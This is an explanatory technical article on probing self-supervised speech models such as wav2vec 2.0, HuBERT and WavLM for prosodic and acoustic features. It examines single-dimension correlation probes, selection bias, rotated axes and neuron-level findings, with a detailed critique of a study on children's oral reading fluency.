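# Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models for Pitch, Speech Rate, Phrasing and Other Acoustic Features

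## Speech models, measurable features and probes

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network pretrained on audio without transcripts, speaker names or other labels. The network turns sound into long vectors of numbers, called representations, which engineers use to build speech recognisers, speaker-identification systems and emotion detectors. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, so researchers use probing to look for meaning afterwards. They measure a familiar property of the speech, such as pitch or speed, and check how well a simple procedure can predict it from the representations.

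Most of the properties discussed here belong to prosody, which is the pitch, timing, loudness and phrasing of speech, as distinct from its words. Researchers sometimes have a practical reason to look for them. In *Deep Learning for Assessment of Oral Reading Fluency*, Vaidya, Sahoo and Rao (2024) built a system on a pretrained speech model to predict how teachers would rate children's reading aloud. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.827, against 0.794 for an earlier system with hand-designed features. Because the newer system was opaque, they probed it to find out which properties of the reading its representations carried.

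### What the models learn from and what they output

The three models that recur in this research, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, share most of their architecture. Each passes a raw waveform of 16,000 samples per second through a convolutional encoder, a stack of seven layers that slide filters along the signal. The layers advance in steps of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320 samples, so the encoder outputs one vector every 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame and covers about 25 milliseconds of sound. A transformer, a second stack of layers, then updates each frame's vector with information from the other frames in the recording. The smaller versions have 12 transformer layers and vectors of 768 dimensions; the large versions have 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. For a 25-second recording, each transformer layer of a large model outputs roughly 1,250 vectors,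 or about 1.3 million numbers.

The models differ mainly in their training task. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid about half of the frames in each training recording, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame, the network had to pick the correct sound code from 101 candidates, and the 100 wrong ones came from other hidden frames of the same recording. The codes belong to a finite set that the network learns during the same training.

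Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, kept the hidden stretches but prepared the labels before training. They described each frame by 39 numbers that summarise the shape of its spectrum (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, and their rates of change) and sorted the frames into 100 clusters. They then trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. Next, they sorted the outputs of that network's sixth layer into 500 clusters and trained a fresh network on these new labels.

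WavLM learns to predict the same kind of labels as HuBERT, but from harder input. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed noise or a second speaker into a fifth of the training recordings, always over less than half of the recording, and trained the network to predict the labels of the original speech. They trained the larger versions on 94,000 hours of audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube audio and European Parliament sessions. The mixing seems to help the network tell voices apart. Without it, the error rate for identifying who spoke when rose from 4.55 to 6.03 per cent.

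None of these tasks targets pitch, speech rate or phrasing. If the representations carry such features, it is as a by-product of predicting hidden sound.

### Averaging a recording into one vector

A model gives a vector per frame, but many features have only one value per recording. Speech rate is an example. The usual way to bring the two together is to average all the frame vectors of a layer:

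pooled embedding = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

where h_t is the vector for frame t and T is the number of frames. Vaidya and colleagues reduced each of 1,447 recordings to 1,024 numbers in this way. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, also averaged over whole utterances before they looked for pitch, loudness and other characteristics of a voice.

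An average does not depend on the order of its values. Suppose one dimension simply followed F0, the vibration rate of the voice. A question that rises steadily from 150 to 250 Hz, a statement that falls steadily from 250 to 150 Hz and a monotone at 200 Hz would then all have the same pooled value, 200 Hz. Averaging removes both the shape of the contour and how much F0 varies.

Averaging need not erase all of this information, because the transformer has already mixed information across frames. For example, some dimension might stay high throughout a rising phrase, and the average would preserve that. How much is lost in practice has to be tested. Vaidya and colleagues worried that pooling would suppress differences between words that matter for fluency, so they tried averaging within each word before combining the words. This version did slightly worse on the teachers' ratings, at 0.821.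 They suggested that faulty word boundaries or the more complex design may be the cause, so the result does not show whether whole-recording averages are good enough.

### The features and how researchers measure them

Listeners hear the fundamental frequency, F0, as pitch. A voice at 200 Hz repeats its waveform every 5 milliseconds, so a program can estimate F0 by comparing the recording with shifted copies of itself and finding the shift that matches best. Praat, a widely used phonetics program, uses this method. By default, it considers values between 75 and 600 Hz and returns 100 estimates per second, according to Praat's *Sound To Pitch*.

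The method's characteristic error is to report a pitch an octave too low. A waveform that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10, and background noise can by chance make the longer shift match better, so the program reports 100 Hz instead of 200. Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* describes these octave drops and the filtering that makes them rarer. They can distort some features more than others. If one frame in twenty dropped an octave in a perfectly monotone 200 Hz voice, the average would fall only to 195 Hz, but the standard deviation would rise from zero to about 22 Hz.

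A laryngograph avoids much of this trouble because it records the contact between the vocal folds through electrodes on the neck instead of using the microphone signal. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, took their pitch values from a 9.6-hour corpus with laryngograph recordings. They matched the values to the model's 20-millisecond frames and dropped the unvoiced frames, which have no F0 because the vocal folds do not vibrate. They made two targets from these data, F0 in hertz and whether a frame's F0 was above or below the speaker's median. A procedure can do well on F0 in hertz largely by separating high-voiced speakers from low-voiced ones, which does not help with pitch relative to the speaker's own range.

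Speech rate is a count of speech units, such as syllables or words, divided by a duration. The count usually comes from forced alignment, in which software uses a recording and its transcript to work out when each word and phone (a single speech sound) begins and ends. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues measured phones per second. Vaidya and colleagues used phones per second, syllables per second and words correct per minute, a standard measure in reading research that combines speed and accuracy. Without a transcript, a researcher can count continuous voiced stretches per second as a rough substitute for syllables per second.

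Phrase boundaries are harder to measure. A boundary is a point where a speaker ends one prosodic group and starts another, and it may involve a pause, a lengthened syllable, a pitch movement or some combination of them. In practice, detection relies heavily on pauses. *Deep Learning For Prominence Detection In Children's Read Speech* (Vaidya, Sabu and Rao, 2021) reports that pause features dominated when features for detecting boundaries in children's reading were selected automatically. The boundary measures in the later fluency study are named boundaryAcc, boundaryFPR and boundaryTN, which probably stand for accuracy, false-positive rate and true negatives, the usual quantities for comparing the breaks a reader made with the breaks a text calls for. If so, these features summarise how well a child phrased a paragraph, not where each boundary falls in time.

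Other features describe how a sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. Band energy is the energy within a given frequency range, computed by splitting a short stretch of signal into its frequency components and adding up the power of those in the range. Researchers often divide it by the total energy so that loudness alone does not raise the value. The spectral rolloff point is the frequency below which a fixed share of the energy lies. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues set that share at 50 per cent and computed the rolloff point with Librosa, an audio-analysis library. Rolloff is higher for a hissing sound than for a vowel, and higher for a recording with a lot of high-frequency noise than for a clean one.

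Jitter and shimmer measure small irregularities in the voice. Jitter is the average absolute difference between consecutive vibration periods, divided by the average period. If four periods last 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.133, so the jitter is 0.133 / 5.0, or about 2.7 per cent. Shimmer is the same calculation using the amplitude of each period instead of its length. According to Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter*, people typically measure jitter only on long sustained vowels, and Aalto University's *jitter and shimmer* describes sustained vowels as the clearest case for both measures. But probing studies mostly use running speech, where pitch and loudness change constantly for linguistic reasons.

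Two studies of "pitch variation" may not have measured the same thing, because the term has so many possible definitions. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*, complained that researchers often fail to publish their exact Praat settings, and proposed a standard list of parameters. The basic set has 62 parameters and the extended one, eGeMAPS, has 88. Most are averages and measures of spread over time for a few quantities: F0, loudness, jitter, shimmer, the resonances of the vocal tract and the balance between low and high frequencies. Pitch is expressed in semitones above 27.5 Hz, or 12 × log₂(F0 / 27.5), so a step from 100 to 110 Hz counts the same as a step from 200 to 220 Hz. The open-source program openSMILE computes the whole list. It searches for F0 between 55 and 1,000 Hz, so a creaky voice at 60 Hz falls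 inside its range but outside Praat's default range.

### Measurement error as a ceiling

Researchers score a probe against the measured value of a feature, which can differ greatly from the true value. In Praat's *Voice 5. Comparison with other programs*, Paul Boersma describes adding 1 per cent of white noise to a synthetic vowel with perfectly regular periods, so the correct jitter was zero. Praat, which measures a period by matching whole stretches of waveform, gave 0.02 per cent. The clinical program MDVP, which measures from peak to peak, gave 0.6 per cent, a level Boersma calls almost pathological. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues noticed that noise was also spoiling their measurements of real recordings from LibriSpeech, a large audiobook corpus, so they hand-picked two sets of 100 cleaner utterances for their correlations.

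Random error of this kind puts a ceiling on the score of any probe. Psychometricians describe it with the attenuation formula. When only the feature has measurement error, the formula reads

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from real differences. Say the average pitch of a set of recordings truly varies with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and the measurement adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 Hz. The variances are 400 and 100, so the reliability is 400 / 500 = 0.8. A probe that recovered the true pitch perfectly would still correlate with the measured pitch at only √0.8, or 0.89. One whose predictions correlated with the true pitch at 0.90 would appear to reach 0.80.

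The formula assumes that the measurement errors are unrelated to the representation, which can be false. If noise inflates the jitter readings and the representation also encodes the noise level, a probe can predict the inflated readings by predicting the noise. Its score for jitter may be high even though it has learned nothing about the regularity of the voice. Measurement error can therefore raise or lower a score, and a low score for jitter or shimmer in running speech is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

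### Probes and their scores

Most of this work follows the definition of a probe in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), which is about models of text. Let f be the original model and f_l(x) the representation that its layer l produces for an input x. A probe is a second function, g, that predicts some property z from f_l(x). The researcher fits g on examples with known values of z and keeps f frozen, so the fitting cannot change the representations. The probe's score depends on the model, the choice of g, and the examples used to fit and test g.

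Three kinds of probe appear in the speech literature. A single-dimension correlation probe finds the dimension that correlates most strongly with the feature and measures its correlation on held-out recordings. A linear probe predicts the feature from a weighted sum of all the dimensions, with weights fitted to the training examples. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, so it can also find nonlinear relations.

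The scores come in different units as well. Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale and offset, which makes it suitable for a raw dimension that has no units. R² is stricter, since it compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of always guessing the average:

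R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

with yᵢ for the measured values and ŷᵢ for the predictions. Suppose three recordings have pitches of 150, 200 and 250 Hz and a probe predicts 200, 250 and 300. The correlation is a perfect 1. The squared errors sum to 7,500, against 5,000 for guessing the average each time, so R² is −0.5. Even where the predictions have no such offset, the two scales read differently: a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49.

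For yes-or-no targets, such as whether a frame contains a boundary, researchers often report F1. It combines precision, the share of the probe's detections that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a recording has ten boundaries and a probe marks eight places, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Tanibata and colleagues used R² for F0 in hertz and F1 for their other tasks, including relative pitch, so their two pitch scores are not on the same scale.

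Whether a probe's score is high or low, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, depends on what it is compared with. Several studies of text models found that probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Researchers have nonetheless taken good scores as evidence that a representation is of high quality, that the information in it is easy to extract, or even that the model uses that information in its own task. They have taken poor scores to mean that the information is missing or unusable. The same score cannot support all these different claims equally well, which raises the question of what researchers can conclude about a speech model from a high or low score on a probe for pitch or phrasing.

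## Correlating one dimension at a time

The single-dimension correlation probe is the simplest way to look for a feature in a representation. Vaidya and colleagues made early use of it on a speech model in their study of children's reading, carried out in 2022 and published in 2024. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024), Lin, Lin and colleagues still knew of little or no work on the individual neurons (dimensions) of speech models.

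### The recordings, the vectors and the features

The 1,447 recordings come from 165 children aged 10 to 14 who study English as a second language. The children read aloud from a pool of 148 paragraphs, each 50 to 70 words long, and the average recording lasts 25 seconds. Two English teachers rated each recording for comprehensibility on a scale from 0 to 5, running from word-by-word reading to fluent, expressive reading.

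Vaidya and colleagues probed two vectors for each recording. The first was the 1,024-dimensional pooled embedding from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 model. The second was the output of the bottleneck, the last hidden layer of a small network they trained to predict the teachers' ratings from this embedding. The network's hidden layers have 128, 64 and 4 units. The researchers reasoned that a four-unit layer would keep only the features that matter for fluency.

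The wav2vec 2.0 model was fine-tuned on transcribed speech, so it was not purely self-supervised. *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h*, the model's page by Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, describes it as both pretrained and fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Learning to transcribe speech may well make a network better at tracking individual sounds, and therefore speech rate. The results therefore cannot show what a model learns from unlabelled audio alone.

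The 19 features were those that contributed most to predicting the ratings in the earlier hand-designed system. They included three speech-rate measures, three phrase-boundary measures, the average and spread of energy in several frequency bands, and the standard deviation of pitch in semitones.

### Choosing a dimension and testing it

The researchers put 70 per cent of the recordings in a training set and 30 per cent in a test set, which is about 1,013 and 434 recordings. No child appeared in both. They then applied two formulas to each feature:

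k = argmaxᵢ Corr(X_train[i], Y_train), for i = 1, …, d

P = Corr(X_test[k], Y_test)

Here X[i] is the list of values that dimension i takes across the recordings, Y is the list of measured values of the feature, and d is the number of dimensions in the vector. Corr is the Pearson correlation, and argmax returns the i with the highest correlation.

For phones per second, the first formula computes the correlation with each of the 1,024 dimensions on the training recordings. Suppose dimension 611 has the strongest correlation, at 0.62. The second formula then correlates only dimension 611 with phones per second on the 434 test recordings. If the result is 0.58, that is the score for phones per second. The procedure uses the training data only to choose the dimension.

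Vaidya and colleagues gave two reasons for not training a probe. The first was that a trained probe needs a lot of tuning, both of its complexity and of its training settings. The second was that even a simple linear regression would overfit the pooled embedding, which has more dimensions than there are training recordings. The second reason does not apply to the bottleneck, since 1,013 recordings are plenty for a regression with four inputs. Using the same method for both vectors is consistent, but it means that the probe uses a quarter of the bottleneck and about a thousandth of the pooled embedding.

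The researchers found that the phrase-boundary and speech-rate features correlated with dimensions of both the pooled embedding and the bottleneck, more strongly in the bottleneck. Most of the band-energy and pitch features correlated with some dimension of the pooled embedding, but these correlations weakened in the bottleneck. The researchers concluded that the pretrained model captures all these features, and that the later layers discard most of the energy and pitch information and perform "additional feature learning" to compute the phrase-boundary measures.

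To rank the features by importance, they divided each feature's score in the bottleneck by its score in the pooled embedding. This ratio is unreliable when the scores are low. If a feature scores 0.10 in the pooled embedding and 0.05 in the bottleneck, its ratio is 0.5. But with 434 test recordings, sampling error can easily shift each score by 0.05. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the feature might appear to vanish in the bottleneck or to double.

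The choice of recordings also affects the scores. The dataset includes only readings above 70 correct words per minute, which narrows the range of speeds. If a dimension tracks speed with a random error of 10 words per minute, and the children's speeds have a standard deviation of 30 words per minute, the correlation is 30 / √(30² + 10²), or 0.95. If the standard deviation is only 15, the correlation falls to 0.83, even though the error is the same. The same model might therefore score higher for speech rate on readers with a wider range of speeds.

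### Why the test recordings must be separate

The highest of many correlations tends to be too high. To see how large the effect is here, imagine that all 1,024 dimensions are independent of each other and none of them has anything to do with the feature. Each would still have some small correlation with it by chance. Over n recordings, these chance correlations average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1 / √(n − 1), which is 0.031 for 1,013 recordings. The highest of 1,024 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best dimension would therefore have a training correlation of about

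3.25 × 0.031 ≈ 0.10

even though the vector contained no information about the feature at all.

The test set removes this bias, because a useless dimension selected by coincidence has an expected correlation of zero in new recordings. Individual test scores still have a standard deviation of about 0.048, so a useless dimension will often score 0.05 and occasionally 0.10. With 19 features, one or two scores around 0.10 would not be surprising.

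Other fields have the same problem. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns brain researchers about "double dipping", which means using the same data first to select something and then to measure it. In the statistics paper *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), Fan, Shao and Zhou studied how strongly the best combination of s variables out of p can correlate with a target by chance. The single-dimension probe is the case where s is 1. In one of their examples, 25 measurements selected from 47,292 predicted the activity of a gene in 90 people with a correlation of 0.92. They argued that even a fit this good should be compared with what noise alone could produce.

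For a single variable there is a convenient formula. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved that when p is large, the strongest chance correlation in either direction is unlikely to exceed

√(1 − p^(−2/(n − 2)))

by much. The result assumes that the feature is normally distributed, but it allows the p variables to have any distribution and to be related to each other. That matters because the dimensions of a speech model are not independent. For 1,024 dimensions and 1,013 recordings, the limit is 0.117. For 100 recordings it is 0.36, so a small study that skipped the test set could report an impressive correlation for a feature that the model does not encode.

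These calculations treat the recordings as independent, but each child made about nine of them. That makes little difference for a feature that changes from one reading to the next. But a child's average pitch changes little, so nine recordings of one child add little more information than one. In the extreme case where pitch and the dimensions were constant for each child, the training set would amount to about 115 observations and Zhang's limit would rise to 0.34. The test set would amount to about 50, and a useless dimension's score would have a standard deviation of 0.14. A test correlation of 0.2 for a feature like pitch would therefore be weak evidence.

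Repeated recordings are also why no child should be in both the training and test sets. A dimension might happen to be high for the training children with high voices, perhaps because they used a different microphone. If other recordings of the same children were in the test set, the coincidence would carry over and inflate the test score. The split separates children but not paragraphs, so the same problem can still arise with texts. A paragraph with many "s" sounds has more high-frequency energy whoever reads it. A dimension that responds to those sounds could score well for band energy on familiar paragraphs and worse on new ones.

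Holding out recordings can slightly understate how well the best dimension would do, because the dimension with the highest correlation on the training set may not have the highest true correlation. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes a related problem in studies of text models. Researchers often use one probe both to rank the neurons and to evaluate the ranking, so they cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a bad ranking or a bad probe. In the reading study, choosing the wrong dimension is unlikely to matter much. When the true correlation is about 0.5, the training estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.024. A dimension with a true correlation of 0.48 could easily beat one at 0.50, but one at 0.30 almost never would.

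### Strong negative correlations

The first formula, as printed, takes the maximum of the signed correlations, so it can miss a strong negative one. Suppose one dimension correlates with speech rate at −0.80 and the highest correlation among the others is +0.30. The formula selects the dimension at +0.30, which explains 9 per cent of the variance, over the one at −0.80, which explains 64 per cent. A dimension that falls as speech gets faster is as informative as one that rises, since multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. Taking the absolute value of each correlation would fix this.

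The omission probably matters more for the bottleneck than for the pooled embedding. Among the embedding's 1,024 dimensions, at least one probably has a positive correlation nearly as strong as the strongest negative one. The bottleneck has only four units, and none of them may have such a correlation. For instance, all four might rise with the teachers' ratings. Any feature that is lower in better readers would then tend to correlate negatively with every unit, and the probe's score would be negative or negligible even if the bottleneck had preserved the feature well.

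It is unclear how much this affected the results. One feature the researchers found in the bottleneck was boundaryFPR, apparently a false-positive rate for breaks, which should be lower in good readers. Either at least one unit's value fell as the ratings rose, or the researchers' code used absolute values that the printed formula omits.

### Features spread over many dimensions

A single-dimension probe can also miss a feature that is perfectly easy to compute from the whole vector. Let z₁ to z_k be k independent dimensions, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the feature be their scaled sum:

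y = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Dividing by √k gives y a variance of 1 as well. Since the dimensions are independent, the covariance of y with any one of them is 1 / √k, and because both variances are 1, this is also their correlation. The more dimensions there are in the sum, the less each of them reveals:

| Dimensions in the sum (k) | Correlation of each with the feature | Variance each explains |
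| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.250 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.1% |

A linear probe with a weight of 1 / √k on each dimension would predict the feature without error in every row. The single-dimension probe would give a correlation of 0.125 for k = 64, and a researcher might conclude that the model barely represents the feature. For k = 1,024, the true correlation of every dimension is about one standard deviation of the correlations expected by chance, so the probe could not distinguish a perfectly decodable feature from an absent one.

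Choosing the dimension with the highest training correlation inflates that correlation here too. If 64 dimensions each had a true correlation of 0.125, the best one would reach about 0.20 on 1,013 training recordings and fall back to around 0.125 on the test set. A drop between training and test therefore doesn't mean that the feature is missing.

Some evidence suggests that real models spread features out. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of text models, started from the expectation that some properties would sit in a few focused neurons and others in larger groups. To find both, its method trains a classifier on all the neurons, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and then ranks the neurons by their weights.

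For speech, Lin and colleagues looked for sets of neurons from the start, mostly in MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT. They divided pitch into three ranges at about 129 and 180 Hz and recorded which neurons were often among the most active 1 per cent for each phone in each range. They then kept the neurons that responded to at least 80 per cent of the phones in one range but less than 80 per cent in each of the others. The resulting set of pitch neurons overlapped with the set they found for the speaker's gender. These neurons come from a wider layer of 3,072 units inside each transformer layer, so the sets do not show how pitch is arranged in the vectors that the transformer layers output. Finding a set of pitch neurons also does not rule out that a single neuron would be enough.

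Other researchers have looked at directions in the output vectors, which are weighted sums of dimensions, and at subspaces, which are groups of such directions. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that in two speech models, the directions that carry speaker information are at right angles to those that carry phone information. Removing the speaker directions left little information about the speaker and made phones easier to tell apart. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) extends the finding to wav2vec 2.0 and to lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. The subspaces for phones, tones and speakers were again largely at right angles. A model can therefore keep two kinds of information well separated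 even when every direction involved draws on hundreds of dimensions. These findings don't settle whether single dimensions have any special status compared with other directions.

A low score means different things for the two vectors in the reading study, because a feature can be spread across more dimensions in the pooled embedding than in the bottleneck. When the dimensions are uncorrelated, the R² of the best linear prediction is the sum of their squared correlations with the feature, so it cannot exceed the number of dimensions times the largest of these squares. If the strongest correlation in the bottleneck is 0.2, a linear combination of the four units can explain at most 4 × 0.04, or 16 per cent, of the variance. For the pooled embedding, the same calculation gives 1,024 × 0.04, or about 41, which sets no limit because R² can never exceed 1.

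The fading of pitch and band energy in the bottleneck is therefore better evidence of a real loss than an equally low score in the pooled embedding would be, but it is not conclusive. All four units help predict the same ratings, so they are probably correlated, and the limit does not hold for correlated dimensions. For example, one unit might contain pitch plus a large amount of another signal, and a second unit only that other signal. Neither would correlate much with pitch, yet subtracting the second from the first would recover pitch exactly.

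Even if the loss is real, pitch and energy may still matter for fluency, because they helped to predict the ratings in the earlier system. Speech rate and phrasing may have been enough for the small network to predict the ratings without pitch and energy. Or the network may have used pitch and energy in its first two layers and passed on only their combined effect on the rating.

### What a higher score in the bottleneck means

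Vaidya and colleagues took the higher phrase-boundary scores in the bottleneck as a sign that the small network had learned something extra, but the bottleneck cannot hold any information about a recording's phrasing that the pooled embedding lacks. The network computes the four bottleneck values from the pooled embedding alone, and its weights are fixed after training. Anyone who has the pooled embedding can therefore calculate those values and use them to predict phrase boundaries by any method.

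Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let F be the feature, C the pooled embedding and g(C) the bottleneck. The mutual information I(F; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about F. For any function g,

I(F; C) ≥ I(F; g(C))

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this inequality to probes of text models and found the same kind of apparent contradiction as in the reading study. In one experiment, they predicted the part of speech of Turkish words from the vectors of BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding sentence into account, and from simpler vectors that depend only on the word itself. In principle, one can recover the word from its BERT vector, so the BERT vectors contain at least as much information as the simpler ones. Yet probing left 0.36 bits of uncertainty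 with BERT and only 0.23 bits with the simpler vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the difference to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data.

In the reading study, the probe itself is limited to one dimension. For the earlier example of a feature that is a scaled sum of 64 dimensions, the best single dimension of the pooled embedding correlates with the feature at 0.125. If the small network adds up those 64 dimensions and passes the result to one bottleneck unit, that unit correlates with the feature at 1. The network raises the score only by combining information that was already in the embedding.

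Gathering information can still be valuable, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a way to measure it. Their main example is an encrypted message. An encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But for any ordinary reader, decryption makes the message far more useful. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of predictors that the reader is able to use:

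usable information = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y, first without and then with access to X. If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information, which processing X cannot increase. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed error spread, the usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of Y. If V is further restricted to linear functions of one dimension, R² is replaced by the squared correlation between Y and the best dimension. By this measure, the usable information in the 64-dimension example rises from 1.6 to 100 per cent of the variance.

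"Additional feature learning" is thus a fair description if it means that the small network combined scattered information about phrasing into one or more units. The higher scores do not prove that it did, because a unit can also correlate with phrasing by tracking the ratings. Suppose a boundary measure correlates with the ratings at 0.6 and a bottleneck unit correlates with them at 0.8. Even if the unit and the measure are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If the best dimension of the pooled embedding reaches only 0.40, the bottleneck will appear to have learned about phrase boundaries, although its unit only predicts how a teacher would rate the reading. Vaidya and colleagues suspected that speech rate correlates with good prosody in their data, which would make phrasing predictable from speed.

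The way the data were divided could also explain some of the increase. The researchers describe six groups of recordings for training and testing the rating system and a separate 70–30 split for the probes, but they don't explain how the two relate. If the small network trained on recordings that were later used to test the probe, it may have partly memorised their ratings. Its units would then correlate with those ratings, and with any feature related to them, more strongly than they would for children it had not trained on.

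One way to separate these explanations would be to compare recordings that received the same rating. If a bottleneck unit still correlated with the boundary measure among them, it would have to encode information about phrasing beyond the rating. Another way would be to predict the boundary measure from a weighted sum of all 1,024 dimensions of the pooled embedding. If that did as well as the best bottleneck unit, the information was already linearly available in the embedding and the single-dimension probe had missed it.

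## Does the choice of axes matter?

The score of a single-dimension probe depends on the coordinate system of the vectors. Suppose a representation has two independent dimensions, z₁ and z₂, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and z₁ is exactly a recording's average pitch on a standardised scale. The best single dimension then correlates with pitch at 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives every recording new coordinates:

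u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

The distances between recordings stay the same, but u₁ correlates with pitch at 0.71 and u₂ at −0.71. The best single dimension now explains half the variance in pitch instead of all of it.

A linear probe makes the same predictions either way. Its weights are 1 and 0 on the old axes, and 0.71 and −0.71 on the new ones. A recording at (1.2, 0.4) moves to (1.13, −0.57), and the probe predicts 0.71 × 1.13 + 0.71 × 0.57, which is 1.2 again. In general, if a rotation matrix Q turns each vector x into Qx, the probe needs the weights Qw instead of w, and

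(Qw)ᵀ(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = wᵀx

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for every rotation. An unpenalised regression finds the new weights by itself.

Rotating a 1,024-dimensional representation can almost completely hide a feature from single-dimension scores. If one dimension equals the feature, and all the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a random rotation spreads the feature over all of them. Its correlation with a typical dimension then falls from 1 to 0.03, as in the earlier example. The same feature can therefore sit in one dimension or be spread over a thousand, depending on the axes. A single-dimension score is informative about the model only if the model's own axes are special in some way.

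### When a single dimension can mean something

Whether the axes are special depends on where in the network the vector comes from. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands each frame's vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and combines the results into a vector of the original size. The axes matter for the hidden units because the function acts on each one separately. For example, a function that replaces negative values with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same starting point is (0, −1.41), and the function moves it to the origin, (0, 0), instead. Rotating the hidden units would therefore change what the network computes, so it is at least plausible that training gives single units distinct roles.

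The output of a whole layer is different, for reasons that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain for language models in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Each layer reads these output vectors and writes back to them through weight matrices, so one could rotate all the vectors, build the opposite rotation into the matrices and get a network that computes the same function. When the researchers did this to a language model, after simplifying a normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes, its loss hardly changed. By this argument, there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with any one dimension of a layer's output. The pooled embedding in the reading study is an average of such outputs.

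In practice, the axes of these outputs are not quite arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 1,280 dimensions and found that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. They computed the kurtosis of the vectors, a measure of how common extreme values are. It should be about 3 if the axes have no special role, but it was far above 3 on the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The researchers ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that sets the step size for each weight separately.

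*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) supports that suspicion. It proves that a class of training rules, including Adam, depends on the coordinate system, while plain gradient descent does not. In one experiment, two copies of a transformer computed the same function at the start, but the coordinates inside their attention heads were rotated relative to each other. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56 per cent. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were also trained with Adam, so the dimensions of speech models probably have some special status too.

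But a dimension can stand out without encoding anything about the input. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the dimensions with extreme values in language models hardly seem to vary with the input, and suggests that they are by-products of the training algorithm. A dimension that never changes cannot encode pitch, though the network can still depend on it. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few such dimensions significantly disrupts BERT and similar models.

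### Neurons for phones, gender and pitch

The hidden units of the feed-forward blocks are therefore the most natural place to look for features in single units. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) identifies only a handful of papers that have looked at individual neurons in speech models. In one of them, Lin and colleagues located sets of neurons for phones, gender and pitch among the 3,072 hidden units of each MelHuBERT layer. They found similar patterns in HuBERT and WavLM, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low for gender and pitch.

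To test whether the neurons matter, they fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers and then erased the gender neurons' contribution to the rest of the network. Erasing the female neurons raised the error rate by 18.6 percentage points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the male neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. Random damage would not affect one gender so much more than the other. However, fine-tuning had already made the patterns for gender and pitch much more distinct, so they may be less distinct in the purely self-supervised model.

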